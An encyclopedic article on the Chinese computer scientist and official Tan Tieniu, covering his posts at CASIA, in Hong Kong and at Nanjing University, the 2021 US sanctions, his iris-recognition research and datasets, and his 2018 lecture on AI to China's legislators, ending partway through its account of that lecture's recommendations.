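# Tan Tieniu: biometrics research, public office and advice on artificial intelligence in China

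## Tan's career at CASIA, in the Academy and in government

Tan Tieniu (谭铁牛) is a Chinese computer scientist and senior official. He works on biometrics, the recognition of people by measurable features of the body or behaviour, such as the iris, face or gait. He has run a national laboratory and a research institute in Beijing and served as a deputy head of the central government's office in Hong Kong, and he has been the Communist Party secretary of Nanjing University since September 2022. Readers of Chinese AI policy mostly know him for a lecture on artificial intelligence that he gave to China's top legislators in 2018. They may also have seen his name on a US sanctions list or in connection with the World Data Organization (WDO), a membership body on data governance in Beijing. He has chaired its council since March 2026.

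### The institutions and how the posts combine

Tan spent most of his career inside the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), a state body that runs research institutes and elects leading scientists as members, or academicians. At the end of 2012 it had 124 institutions directly under it, 104 of them research institutes, according to the page carrying his official biography, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *TAN Tieniu* (2013). One of these is the Institute of Automation (CASIA) in Beijing, whose National Laboratory of Pattern Recognition (NLPR) worked on methods for computers to sort and identify images, speech and text. The Institute of Automation's page *Tieniu Tan* lists him as a professor at the laboratory under its new name, the "New Laboratory of Pattern Recognition", which is now part of a state key laboratory for AI systems that combine several kinds of data.

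In 2018 Tan addressed members of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's parliament. The full NPC meets once a year. Between those sessions the Standing Committee, a much smaller permanent body, passes most Chinese laws. It also invites specialists to lecture its members on subjects likely to come before them.

In China it is ordinary for one person to be a professor, an administrator and a Party official, sometimes all at once. Membership of the Academy is a lifelong honour with no managerial duties, so an academician can take almost any other job. Research institutes and public universities are state bodies, and each has a Party committee alongside its administrative head. At a university, the Party committee makes the final decisions on strategy and senior appointments, while the president handles daily management and normally sits on the committee as a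 deputy secretary.

The career of Tang Hongwu, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, shows how people move between the two tracks. Tang was Party secretary of one university, then president and later Party secretary of a second, and in July 2026 became president of a third, Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou. According to Xinhua's *唐洪武同志任中山大学校长* (2026), the Party's central leadership approved the last appointment, which carries vice-ministerial rank, and an official from the Party's Central Organization Department announced it on campus. The same department handles personnel for Nanjing University, which is in the same tier. A scientist who rises this far is therefore part of the Party's system of senior appointments, even if he continues to publish.

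Tan's main posts, with the dates that the official pages support, are these:

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1989–1997 | Research fellow, senior research fellow and lecturer, University of Reading |
| From January 1998 | Professor at the NLPR, CASIA |
| 1998–2013 | Director of the NLPR |
| 2000–2007 | Director general of CASIA |
| 2013 (start and end dates uncertain) | Deputy secretary-general of CAS and head of its Bureau of International Cooperation |
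| December 2016 to 2022 | Deputy director of the central government's Liaison Office in Hong Kong |
| From September 2022 | Party secretary of Nanjing University |
| From 30 March 2026 | Chairman of the council, WDO |

### From Xi'an to the head of CASIA

Tan comes from Chaling County in Hunan Province. The Academy gives his year of birth as 1964, while the US Treasury lists two dates, October 1963 and 20 January 1964. He joined the Communist Party in 1983 and completed a first degree in electronic engineering at Xi'an Jiaotong University in 1984. He then earned a master's degree (1986) and a doctorate (1989) at Imperial College London. In October 1989 he joined the computer science department at the University of Reading, where he stayed for eight years.

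He came back to China in January 1998 as a full professor at the NLPR and became its director the same year. Two years later, at about 36, he also became director general of the whole institute. From 2000 to 2007 he headed both. A laboratory director shapes a research programme and decides whom to recruit for it. The head of a CAS institute divides money, posts and space among its laboratories and answers to Academy headquarters for all of them. As director of the NLPR, Tan therefore had a direct stake in how he divided CASIA's resources.

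It is hard to establish how much CASIA changed while Tan was director. The Chinese Academy of Sciences biography gives the dates of his directorship but no budget, staff numbers or list of new groups, so any claim that he transformed the institute would need other evidence. His work building up a research field is better documented. By 2013 he had been founding chair of the International Conference on Biometrics, of a workshop on visual surveillance under the IEEE (the international engineers' association), and of the Asian and the Chinese conferences on pattern recognition. He was also president of the IEEE Biometrics Council and first vice-president of the International Association of Pattern Recognition. Such posts give a researcher a say in which problems a young field studies and whose papers it publishes, and they gave CASIA a standing abroad that a domestic laboratory would not otherwise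 have had.

Tan kept publishing while he held office. The 2013 biography credits him with more than 400 papers and more than 70 patents, and the biography for Hong Kong Baptist University's *2024 Winter School on Biometrics* with more than 600 papers. That makes roughly 200 papers in a decade that he spent largely at Academy headquarters, in Hong Kong and in Nanjing. Some twenty papers a year is too many to write alongside his official duties, so he probably signed as the senior member of a large group, the Center for Research on Intelligent Perception and Computing, which he kept directing at CASIA after he gave up the NLPR.

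### Academy headquarters

Sources disagree about Tan's next post. Some biographies say he was a vice-president of CAS in 2013 and 2014. However, a page dated 5 June 2013 in the Academy's section on its administrators listed him as deputy secretary-general and director general of the Bureau of International Cooperation. *嘉宾介绍*, an undated speaker page from the China Computer Federation (CCF), also lists him as deputy secretary-general. He may have been promoted later, but the Academy's listing settles which posts he held in mid-2013.

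The difference between a vice-president and a deputy secretary-general matters for judging Tan's influence. Vice-presidents belong to the small group that leads the Academy under its president, while a deputy secretary-general helps run headquarters one level down. Tan's job at the international bureau was still substantial, because the bureau manages the Academy's dealings with foreign academies, universities and funders. He had spent more than a decade in Britain, and in 2014 the Royal Academy of Engineering, Britain's national engineering academy, elected him a fellow.

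The English translation of his 2018 lecture also calls him deputy secretary-general of CAS, more than a year after the press reported his move to Hong Kong. He may have nominally kept the Academy title, but it is at least as likely that somebody reused an old biographical note. His old titles tend to stay in use after he leaves a job. The 2024 winter school still introduced him as a deputy director of the Liaison Office, directly above a line that placed him at Nanjing University.

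### Hong Kong

Tan's appointment to the Liaison Office in Hong Kong, reported at the end of December 2016, moved him from science administration into politics. The office represents the central government in the territory, maintains Beijing's contacts with Hong Kong's parties, business groups, universities and media, and reports back on them. It has no formal part in making Hong Kong's laws, and its influence comes from people there knowing that it speaks for Beijing. Tan was one of several deputy directors, of whom there were at least seven by the summer of 2021.

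The US and Chinese governments disagree sharply about how the office uses that influence. Covington's *US Issues Hong Kong Business Advisory and Hong Kong Related Sanctions* (2021), a law firm's note to clients, quotes the US State Department as calling the office Beijing's "main platform for projecting its influence in Hong Kong" and accusing it of repeatedly undermining the autonomy that China had promised the territory. Beijing regards the office's work as the ordinary business of a central government in one of its own regions. Neither government's statements make clear which of the office's tasks fell to Tan.

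### The US sanctions of 16 July 2021

The sanctions were a response to the national security law that China's legislature enacted for Hong Kong on 30 June 2020. Two weeks later President Trump signed the Hong Kong Autonomy Act, which lets the US government penalise foreigners who help China break its commitments on the territory's autonomy, and foreign banks that knowingly do significant business with them. The same day he issued Executive Order 13936, which declared a national emergency over Hong Kong and gave the government further powers against people involved in developing or carrying out the security law.

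The Biden administration used the executive order a year later, on 16 July 2021, when the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) added seven people to its list of Specially Designated Nationals, the main US register of sanctioned persons. Martina and Brunnstrom, reporting for Reuters, named them as Chen Dong, He Jing, Lu Xinning, Qiu Hong, Tan Tieniu, Yang Jianping and Yin Zonghua, and found from online biographies that all seven were deputy directors of the Liaison Office. Visual Compliance's *Notice of Department of State Sanctions Actions on Hong Kong Normalization* (2021), a compliance firm's summary of the official notice, lists the same names and cites Executive Order 13936 as the legal basis.

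Such a listing freezes any property the person has under US jurisdiction and generally bars Americans from dealing with him. The Federal Register's *Notice of Department of State Sanctions Actions on Hong Kong Normalization* (2021), which covers people listed some months before Tan, describes the same effects. It also shows the kind of ground the State Department relied on, which was a connection with an entity, "including any government entity", that had taken part in developing, adopting or implementing the security law.

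All of this suggests that the US listed Tan because of his position at the Liaison Office. The Liaison Office was the only thing the US government mentioned that the seven had in common. Neither the list of names nor the State Department's description of the office refers to biometrics, video surveillance or CASIA, although Tan had worked on surveillance systems for years and it would not have been hard to make a case against him on that ground. The eminent haematologist Chen Zhu, also a CAS academician, is on the current US list for a similar reason, as a vice-chairperson of the NPC Standing Committee.

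Beijing responded within a week. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Decision to Impose Sanctions* (2021), dated 23 July, the spokesperson called the US measures a grave violation of international law and interference in China's internal affairs. China then imposed its own sanctions under its new Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. It chose seven targets to match the seven deputy directors: the former commerce secretary Wilbur Ross, five people who worked or had worked for congressional commissions or democracy and human rights organisations, and one organisation, the Hong Kong Democratic Council.

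The legal basis of the American sanctions has since changed. In December 2021 the U.S. State Department (2021) reported to Congress under the Hong Kong Autonomy Act on five Liaison Office deputy directors whose actions, in its judgement, had reduced the territory's autonomy. That report became important when the emergency behind Executive Order 13936 expired in July 2026, because people sanctioned only under emergency powers came off the list. OFAC's *Hong Kong-related Designations Updates and Removals* (2026) shows Yang Jianping and Qiu Hong among them. The other five deputy directors sanctioned in 2021, including Tan, moved to a separate list under the Autonomy Act. They are almost certainly the five from the December report.

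The practical effect on Tan is small. His property in the United States remains blocked, and transactions with him are still banned, except for the importation of goods. Foreign banks that deal with him still risk penalties. OFAC's entry lists him in Hong Kong, which he had left by autumn 2022.

### Nanjing University

Tan became Party secretary of Nanjing University in September 2022. This is the senior post at one of China's leading universities, and it gives him more direct authority over people and money than he could have had as one of several deputies in Hong Kong. English versions of the title tend to obscure the Party role. The Academy's English pages call him "Chair of NJU CPC Council", while his fellow's entry at the World Academy of Sciences (TWAS), *Tan Tieniu*, calls him "University Council President", which omits the Party.

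Tan's responsibilities as Party secretary extend well beyond engineering. In September 2026 the university presented a set of new projects in the humanities and social sciences. *诚朴立文心 敦行以报国* (Miao Zhicong and Anier, 2026), an article in China's main education newspaper, quoted Tan as wanting those disciplines to serve the Party's governance of the country and help build a distinctively Chinese body of knowledge. Studying and explaining the Party's latest theory was to be their "number one project", and Marxist positions and methods were to guide every discipline. A Party secretary is expected to talk like this, so the remarks are weak evidence of Tan's private convictions, but they show that his office makes him responsible for the political direction of a whole university.

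At a forum on the university's Suzhou campus on 12 July 2026, Tan said the university's scientific priorities were original research, interdisciplinary work and support for industry, and linked them to China's goal of technological self-reliance, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *CAS Member TAN Tieniu Addresses Fourth World Academicians' Forum* (2026).

Tan remained Party secretary of Nanjing University after he became WDO chairman in March 2026, though some biographies wrongly say he left Nanjing then. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *CAS Member TAN Tieniu Elected as the First Chairman of the Council* (2026) gives the Nanjing post as his current one at the time of the election, and he still held it at the forum in July. On 20 October he met more than 60 foreign journalists and student representatives on campus, and Chen Xiyuan's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *“境外媒体对话大学书记/校长”活动亮相南京大学*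 (2026), again called him the university's Party secretary. He had similarly kept his laboratory post when he became director of CASIA.

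## His research on iris recognition and video surveillance

Tan is known as a scientist mainly for his work on iris recognition, which he took up when he returned to Beijing in 1998. The iris is the coloured ring around the pupil. Its furrows, ridges and freckles form before birth, largely at random, so even a person's two eyes have different patterns. John Daugman, a computer scientist at Cambridge, devised the method that the field still builds on. Tan's group looked for other ways to encode the iris's texture, collected image databases that researchers abroad also use, and built cameras that work from farther away. Tan also worked on video surveillance, but much less is public about that work.

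### How the method works

Daugman described the procedure in *How Iris Recognition Works* (2004). A camera first photographs the eye under near-infrared light (700 to 900 nanometres). This light does not bother the subject, and it brings out texture even in dark brown irises, which look almost uniform in ordinary light. The iris should measure at least 70 pixels from centre to edge in the image.

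The software then finds the ring. It tries circles with different centres and radii and looks for the one at which brightness changes most sharply as the circle grows. It starts with a blurred image and moves to finer ones until the circle is accurate to a single pixel. It searches for the pupil and the outer edge of the iris separately, because the pupil usually sits off-centre. A similar search with arcs finds the eyelids. If they cover more than half of the iris, the system discards the image.

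Next the software unrolls the ring into a rectangle, locating each point by its angle around the eye and the fraction of the way it lies from the pupil's edge to the outer edge. The iris then fills the same rectangle whether it was photographed from close up or farther away, and most of the stretching caused by a wider pupil cancels out.

Daugman's software encodes the texture by laying small wave patterns, called Gabor wavelets, over patches of the rectangle. For each patch, it measures how the light and dark bands line up with the wave and records only which quarter of the wave's cycle the result falls in, which takes two bits. The full iris code has 2,048 bits, and a mask of the same length marks the bits that eyelids, eyelashes or reflections have spoiled.

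Matching two irises means counting the bits that differ and dividing by the number usable in both codes. The result is the Hamming distance:

$$HD = \frac{\lVert (code_A \otimes code_B) \cap mask_A \cap mask_B \rVert}{\lVert mask_A \cap mask_B \rVert}$$

Here ⊗ picks out the positions where the codes disagree, ∩ keeps only those that both masks mark as usable, and the double bars count what is left. If 1,800 bits are usable in both codes and 450 of them differ, for example, the distance is 450/1,800, or 0.25. Codes from two unrelated irises would differ in about 900 of those bits, a distance of about 0.5, because each pair of bits is about as likely to differ as to match.

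Unrelated irises can score below 0.5 by chance, but in 9.1 million comparisons between different irises, Daugman found no score below 0.334. Neighbouring bits tend to be the same, so the 2,048 bits vary only as much as 249 independent coin tosses would. Even so, the odds of a chance score under 0.30 are about 1 in 10 billion. In practice, the software slides one code along the other to allow for a tilted head and keeps the lowest score. This gives unrelated irises more chances to match, and *Quick Primer*, Daugman's short summary of the statistics, puts the odds at 0.30 nearer one in a billion. A score of 0.25 is therefore a very safe match.

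### What Tan's group added

Tan told Guo (2018) in *Global vision drives iris-recognition technology* that foreign institutions would neither sell his team iris readers nor share images, so the team had to start from scratch. It built its own cameras. Tan's lecture slides date China's first iris recognition system to 1999.

Its early papers tried other ways to describe the texture. In *Personal Identification Based on Iris Texture Analysis*, Ma, Tan and colleagues (2003) picked the clearest image from a short sequence and measured its texture with a bank of filters designed for irises. They also compared the existing methods on 2,255 sequences from 213 people, which was useful because each laboratory had been testing on its own pictures. In *Efficient iris recognition by characterizing key local variations*, Ma, Tan and colleagues (2004) instead recorded the places where brightness changes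 sharply.

A third method, from 2004, gives an idea of the error rates at the time. Junzhou Huang, Ma, Wang and Tan designed it to encode the direction of the texture. *Local Orientation Based Feature Extraction*, a summary of that work, reports that the method identified all 2,096 images correctly. With the threshold set to allow only one false match in 100,000 comparisons, it wrongly rejected 1.13% of genuine matches. These results come from the group's own laboratory tests and are weak evidence of how the method would perform in a mine or an airport.

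The group's best-known idea is the ordinal measure. An ordinal bit records only which of two regions is brighter. Suppose region A has an average brightness of 120 and region B of 90, so the bit is 1. If the light halves, the readings fall to 60 and 45 and the difference halves too, but the bit is still 1 because A is still brighter. The bit becomes unreliable if the regions are almost equal, at 91 and 90 say, because camera noise can reverse the order. It can also flip if a reflection falls on only one region. In *Iris Recognition*, a lecture for students, Tan (2023) shows a version that compares the combined brightness of two regions with that of two others.

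Sun, Tan and Wang went further in *Robust encoding of local ordinal measures* (2004). They argued that several of the most accurate methods already recorded ordinal relations without describing them that way, and wrote that they had "discovered the secret of iris recognition". Their argument has some merit. A Gabor wavelet gives some parts of a patch positive weight and others negative weight, and Daugman's code keeps only the sign of the total, so each of his bits also records which parts are brighter. Kong and colleagues are more reserved in *An Analysis of IrisCode*, where they present the ordinal reading of Daugman's code as something that "some researchers claim".

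The work on ordinal measures explains and generalises Daugman's iris code more than it replaces it. *Ordinal Measures for Iris Recognition* (Sun and Tan, 2009) gives the fullest account. The group also adapted the idea to palm prints and faces, and in 2018 it inspired the group's neural network for face recognition. Daugman's algorithms kept their commercial lead. Their largest deployment is India's national identity system, which has enrolled 1.25 billion people, according to Daugman's web page, *John Daugman OBE FREng*.

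### The CASIA iris databases

The group's databases have probably reached more researchers than any of its algorithms. CASIA has released iris images to other laboratories since 2002. Version 4, from 2010, contains 54,601 images from more than 1,800 real people and 1,000 artificial "subjects", in six subsets:

| Subset | Contents | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | Very clear close-up images from CASIA's own camera | Studying fine texture |
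| Lamp | Eyes photographed with a nearby lamp on and off | Texture that stretches as the pupil changes size |
| Twins | 100 pairs of twins, photographed at a Beijing twins festival | How far twins' irises differ |
| Distance | Images of both eyes and the face, from a system that works at 3 metres | Recognition at a distance |
| Thousand | 20,000 images of 1,000 people, many with glasses or reflections | Searching large databases |
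| Syn | 10,000 computer-generated images | Large tests without more volunteers |

The figures for use abroad come from CASIA or Tan himself and are not fully consistent. Version 4's documentation listed more than 3,000 users in 70 countries or regions. Tan told Guo in 2018 that more than 20,000 research teams from 180 countries had applied, while his 2023 slides give more than 30,000 researchers from 170. Applying for the data also does not mean that a team used it in a study. Researchers abroad have nevertheless worked with the images. At Michigan State University, Chen, Dass and Jain (2006) tested a measure of image quality on CASIA images and cut the error rate on them by about 20%. Two papers from May 2026 still cite version 4: *Lowering the Barrier to IREX Participation* (2026), on open-source iris software, and *A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models* (2026), on the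 detection of fake irises.

Phillips, Bowyer and Flynn (2007) pointed out in *Comment on the CASIA v1 Iris Dataset* that every pupil in version 1 had been replaced with a disc of uniform brightness, and that the published literature did not mention the editing. In the abstract, they advised researchers to stop using the dataset unless they had a compelling reason that took the editing into account.

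The editing matters because a perfect, evenly coloured disc is far easier to find than a real pupil, so a program tested on version 1 could look much better at locating the iris than it was. In its notes to the database, CASIA said that it had masked the pupils to hide the reflections of its camera's lights, whose design it wanted to protect, and that this affected only the detection of the pupil. This is a partial defence, because the iris texture was intact and comparisons between ways of encoding it kept some value. But a badly placed pupil edge shifts the whole unrolled rectangle, so making the edge easier to find must have made the error rates for complete systems too low. The criticism does not show that Ma and colleagues used edited images in their own 2003 comparison.

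De Marsico, Nappi and colleagues (2017) later called tests on an early set, apparently version 1, "scarcely significant", but they valued the set as one of the first to allow fair comparisons between laboratories.

### The NICE contests

Two contests that outsiders designed and scored provide better evidence of the group's skill. The University of Beira Interior in Portugal ran the Noisy Iris Challenge Evaluation (NICE) on deliberately poor colour photographs, taken in visible light from four to eight metres away while people walked and turned their heads.

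In 2008, NICE.I tested only whether a program could separate usable iris from the rest of the image. The organisers gave each of the 97 registered laboratories 500 practice images, then ran the entries on 500 unseen images and compared the results pixel by pixel with hand-drawn outlines. Tan's team won. Proença and Alexandre (2012), in *Toward Covert Iris Biometric Recognition*, found that most of the winning program's errors lay along the edge of the pupil, which the editing of version 1 had made easy to find.

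NICE.II, in 2010, tested encoding and matching. To keep the comparison fair, every entrant worked from outlines that the winning NICE.I program had produced. The organisers ranked the entries by a separation score:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_E - \mu_I|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_E^2)/2}}$$

The numerator is the gap between the average distance for different eyes (E) and for the same eye (I), and the denominator measures how widely the distances spread. A higher score means less overlap between the two groups, and so fewer errors. Tan's team won again, "by a margin of 41.3%", according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *CASIA Rank First in Noisy Iris Challenge Evaluation-Part II* (2010). This matches the scores in Proença and Alexandre's *Introduction to the special issue on the Recognition of visible wavelength iris images* (2012), which were 2.5748 for Tan's team and 1.8213 for the runner-up.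 The margin is the difference in separation scores and does not mean that the program made 41.3% fewer errors.

Tan's winning program also used more than iris texture. In *The Results of the NICE.II Iris Biometrics Competition*, Bowyer (2012) explained that it combined ordinal measures with the colour of the iris, the texture of the skin around the eye and the way the eyelashes lay. This was sensible for poor photographs, and Bowyer found it especially interesting, but he called the performance modest compared with that of near-infrared systems. In *The Iris Challenge Evaluation 2005*, Phillips, Bowyer and colleagues had reported that the best near-infrared programs accepted more than 99.5% of genuine right eyes while accepting one impostor in 1,000. Tan's NICE.II entry accepted only somewhat more than half of genuine eyes, even at a laxer setting that let through about one impostor in 100.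 When it had to pick a person out of a set, its first guess was right about 74% of the time.

Proença and Alexandre concluded that the technology was not ready for large databases. They estimated that if everyone in the world were enrolled, a combination of the four best programs would put the right person among its top ten candidates in about 2% of searches. They said openly that the goal was to recognise people who do not cooperate or even know they are being identified, and suggested placing several systems along an airport hallway or a city street. The Academy's notice also mentioned systems that would "eventually" work covertly.

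### What is still hard

Tan's 2023 lecture named six open problems in iris recognition: the demands on users, poor images, images from different kinds of camera, fake irises, uneven performance across ethnic groups, and privacy. Zhenan Sun, his long-standing co-author, took over the lecture and kept the same six problems in *Iris Recognition* (Sun, 2025). *Iris Recognition* (IAPR/IEEE Winter School on Biometrics, 2026) again lists Sun as the lecturer.

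The first two problems are largely about getting a good picture. NIST's *IREX 10*, an ongoing test by the US standards agency, shows that even current commercial programs miss people mostly because they blinked, moved or looked away. Discarding the worst 1% of searches cuts the miss rate by almost 20%. CASIA has tried to solve this with better cameras. Its 2021 prototype works at 1 to 10 metres and handles at least three people at once, even if they are walking slowly. Headsets pose a similar problem because their cameras see the eye from the side. *ImmerIris* (2025) provides a dataset for that case.

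The figures on ethnic groups are the most striking in the slides. They compare an unnamed program's errors on three CASIA sets, one of which comes from more than 1,000 people in Nigeria:

| Test set | Equal error rate | Genuine pairs rejected at 0.1% false matches | Genuine pairs rejected at 0.001% false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1.07% | 49.48% | 99.94% |
| Distance | 0.60% | 1.17% | 5.55% |
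| Lamp | 1.85% | 3.53% | 6.88% |

The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where false matches and false rejections are equally common. By that measure the program did better on the African set than on Lamp. But at the strict settings that a large identity system needs, it rejected half or nearly all of the genuine African pairs, a problem that the equal error rate alone does not reveal. The sets also differ in camera and in how people held their eyes, so ethnicity may not explain the whole gap. Sun showed the same numbers in 2025 that Tan had shown in 2023.

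### Surveillance and public security

CASIA commercialised iris recognition through IrisKing, a company it started in late 2006. Its chief executive in 2018 was Ma Li, who was first author on the 2003 and 2004 papers and Tan's first doctoral student in the field. Ma told Guo that a mining company approached the firm in 2007 because fingerprint and face readers failed on workers covered in coal dust. The system checks that only authorised miners go underground, and by 2023 Tan said that many Chinese mines used it routinely. IrisKing also supplied a national platform for finding missing children, with more than 400 places where parents could choose to have a child's irises scanned. According to Tan's slides, the technology has also helped more than 3 million refugees in the Middle East collect United Nations aid. Guo's article lists public security among the customers, and the slides list it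 among the applications, but neither gives details.

Tan's video work was more directly connected with security. In 2008 he received a third prize in Beijing's science and technology awards for a real-time video surveillance and early-warning system. In 2011 he received a second prize in the national awards for technology that interprets video content for security surveillance. From 2012 to 2016 he held a grant to study how to process "social perception data" for public security. Video surveillance systems of this sort generally pick out moving objects from the background, follow them from frame to frame, and raise an alarm when something breaks a rule, such as when a person enters a closed area.

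These titles show that Tan worked on surveillance with state support and that the state valued the results, but not who used the systems or where they ran. "Public security" is also a broad phrase in Chinese, because *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so the grant could have covered accidents and crowds as well as policing. His group's current description of its work is more telling. The SIR group at CASIA, which Tan and Sun lead, says it aims to recognise "non-cooperative" individuals at a distance and lists surveillance, robotics and drones as uses.

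Chinese police run very large camera networks, and Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that the authorities in Xinjiang were collecting iris scans, DNA and fingerprints from residents aged 12 to 65. Connecting Tan with either would require evidence of who supplied the equipment or software, which his prizes and publications do not provide.

The case for his systems is strongest where a mistake about identity does immediate harm. A mine operator needs to know who is underground after an explosion, and an iris scan can identify a child who has been found much faster than a DNA test. Iris recognition also produces far fewer false matches than face recognition, so fewer innocent people should come under suspicion.

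The privacy objection is that people cannot change their irises as they would a password, and that a database built for one purpose can be used for another. Miners and refugees are also poorly placed to refuse a scan. Scanning from a distance makes these problems worse, because people who have to stop and look into a reader at least know about the scan, while a camera that works at ten metres can scan them without their knowledge. Greater accuracy then makes tracking more effective. An iris image may also reveal more than identity. In 2006, Qiu, Sun and Tan published work on classifying people's ethnicity from iris texture, which is clearly dangerous if used by a state that treats ethnic groups differently.

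Tan acknowledged the issue in his 2018 lecture to legislators and in his teaching. In his slides, he proposes technical remedies such as decentralised systems and federated learning, in which devices train a shared model without pooling their images. These would limit the damage from a leak, but they would not protect a person whom the owner of the cameras wants to follow.

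## The 2018 lecture on AI to the legislature's Standing Committee

Tan's lecture to the NPC Standing Committee was called "The Innovative Development and Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence", and its English translation is titled *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018). He surveyed the whole field of AI, including its history, its current state and China's place in it, and closed with eight recommendations. The lecture devotes only a few lines to privacy.

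### The occasion

The NPC Standing Committee met from 22 to 26 October 2018 under its chairman, Li Zhanshu, who also sat on the Party's highest body, the Politburo Standing Committee. Gitter, Bowie and Callan (2018), in a weekly digest of Party news, report that the NPC committee revised the Criminal Procedure Law and passed a law on international judicial assistance. Tan gave his lecture after the session, on 26 October, according to *CHINA-INTERNAL*, a news summary from the Indian research centre CCAS. It was the seventh in a series on special topics for the members who had taken office that March.

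In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, a strategy for making China a leading AI power by 2030. In his lecture, Tan repeated the plan's Chinese text almost phrase for phrase when he described how developed countries use AI to raise their competitiveness and protect national security, and how they compete over "core technologies, top talent and standards". Legislators would expect a lecturer to follow the plan, so these passages are poor evidence of what Tan himself thought. His other choices, especially the figures he cited and the fears he dismissed, are better evidence.

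Five days later, on 31 October, the Politburo held its own study session on AI. The lecturer was Gao Wen, a Peking University professor who sat on the committee advising on the 2017 plan. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), from an American project that translates Chinese technology policy, cites the scholar Yiyi Lu, who says such sessions inform the leaders but also build consensus among them and show lower officials what matters. Tai, Jonkhout and Webster (2018), in *DigiChina Digest*, accordingly read the October session as the latest in a series of political signals about AI.

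Tan's lecture was a weaker signal than the Politburo session on AI, because Xi Jinping spoke at that session and is not a member of the legislature's Standing Committee. Xi made points similar to Tan's, calling for more basic research, Chinese control of core technologies, and AI that is "secure, reliable, and controllable". Tan spoke first, but this does not show that he influenced Xi, since both men drew on the 2017 plan.

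### Six periods and two kinds of AI

Tan divided the history of AI into six periods. In the first, from 1956 to the early 1960s, researchers produced machine proofs of theorems and a checkers program. In the second, lasting until the early 1970s, they set harder goals and failed to meet them. Their machines could not even prove that the sum of two continuous functions is continuous. Expert systems, which imitate a specialist's reasoning in a narrow field, then brought AI into medicine, chemistry and geology until the mid-1980s. The limits of these systems led to a fourth period, a decade of decline. AI then grew steadily from the mid-1990s to 2010 and boomed from 2011, when large datasets and graphics processors made deep neural networks practical.

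He drew six lessons from this. A field needs theory, data, computing power and uses to come together before it can make major breakthroughs. Basic research sustains it, practical demand drives it, and contact with other disciplines speeds it up. Funders must tolerate failure. Finally, planners should set realistic goals, because several of the downturns "were the result of unrealistic development goals".

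That last lesson fits the 1960s better than the 1980s. By Tan's own account, expert systems declined because they lacked common sense, acquired knowledge with difficulty and did not work well with existing databases. More modest targets would not have removed these technical failings. The lesson is also hard to reconcile with his best example of basic research, Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on neural networks for 30 years. A planner in 1995 who funded only realistic goals might well have turned Hinton down. Tolerance of failure is supposed to cover such cases, but Tan did not say how an official could tell research like Hinton's from research that would waste money.

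Tan then distinguished specialized AI from general AI. A specialized system performs one task, which is relatively easy to model because its requirements and limits are clear. Such systems had already beaten the human champion at Go and matched professionals at transcribing speech and diagnosing skin cancer. A general system would handle many kinds of problem and apply what it learned from one to another, as the brain does. He said general AI was "still in its starting phase" and that existing systems were very weak at abstraction and reasoning.

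This was a fair description of the systems of 2018. Tan also called human-level intelligence the field's ultimate goal, and the move towards it the "inevitable trend" of the next generation. His guess about the route has been less accurate. He expected a new theory, drawing much of its inspiration from brain science, to succeed deep learning, but the systems that have since blurred his distinction most are large language models, which are deep neural networks.

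### His figures on China and the United States

Tan thought China could become the world leader in AI, but he also warned of overheating and a bubble. Most of his figures compare China with the United States:

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 1,040 | 2,039 |
| High-quality papers on frontier topics | 248 | 1,325 |
| Authors of papers | 2,267 | 4,804 |
| AI professionals, from LinkedIn data | over 50,000 | over 850,000 |

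The company figures came from a Chinese government institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), and the consultancy Gartner. Quality Alchemist (2019), a blog with notes from a seminar, records a Professor Liang giving a similar figure of 1,011 Chinese AI companies in June 2018. But a count of companies gives a start-up with five employees the same weight as Baidu. It also rises in a bubble, when firms relabel themselves to attract money, and Tan complained in the same lecture that organisations were doing this.

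Tan's side produced the figures for papers by searching journals and leading conferences for keywords such as "deep learning", "brain-like intelligence" and "general intelligence", then applying the Academy's own standard for top papers. The ratio of 5.34 is correct (1,325 divided by 248), though the translation should read "5.34 times as many", not "5.34 times more". The keywords leave out face and speech recognition, where Tan said that Chinese companies were among the world's best. The search therefore shows a large American lead on the topics he chose but is weak evidence about AI research as a whole. The author counts also cannot come from the same papers, unless the Chinese papers averaged nine authors each and the American ones fewer than four.

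Tan said that China ranked first in the number of AI papers but 34th in field-weighted citation impact. This measure divides the citations a paper receives by the world average for similar papers of the same age, so a score of 1 is average. A country's score is the mean over all its papers, so publishing many ordinary papers lowers it. Suppose one country publishes 10,000 papers, 300 of them highly cited, and another publishes 1,000, 100 of them highly cited. The first has three times as many highly cited papers but probably a lower average score.

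*Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that a Tsinghua University study ranked China first in both total AI papers and highly cited ones. Tan cited the same study to show that China led the world in AI investment, but he left out its finding on citations, which would have weakened his case for more basic research.

The LinkedIn figures are the weakest, since many Chinese professionals do not use the site. By those figures, the American AI workforce was about 17 times the size of China's. At the seminar that Quality Alchemist attended, Liang put China's share of the world's AI specialists at 8.9% and America's at 13.9%, a ratio of about 1.6. Liang added that China had a lower percentage of top talent, so Tan's broader point about the shortage of leading researchers still holds.

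### The eight recommendations

Tan's first recommendation was a "rational and pragmatic" approach. He said that after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, local governments and investors had rushed into AI, believing it could do anything. He wanted them to stop chasing short-term profit and accept that AI would take a long time to change industry, transport and medicine. In this passage, among the most independent in the lecture, he criticized officials as well as businesses.

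He then argued for original research, saying that most Chinese innovation was in applications, which made the field "top-heavy", and that China was still following others in theory. He proposed a research centre of the highest international standard that would work on fundamental problems and draw on neuroscience and psychology. His citation figures are weak, but that does little to undermine this argument, because a country can publish many well-cited papers and still rely on ideas from elsewhere for its main methods.

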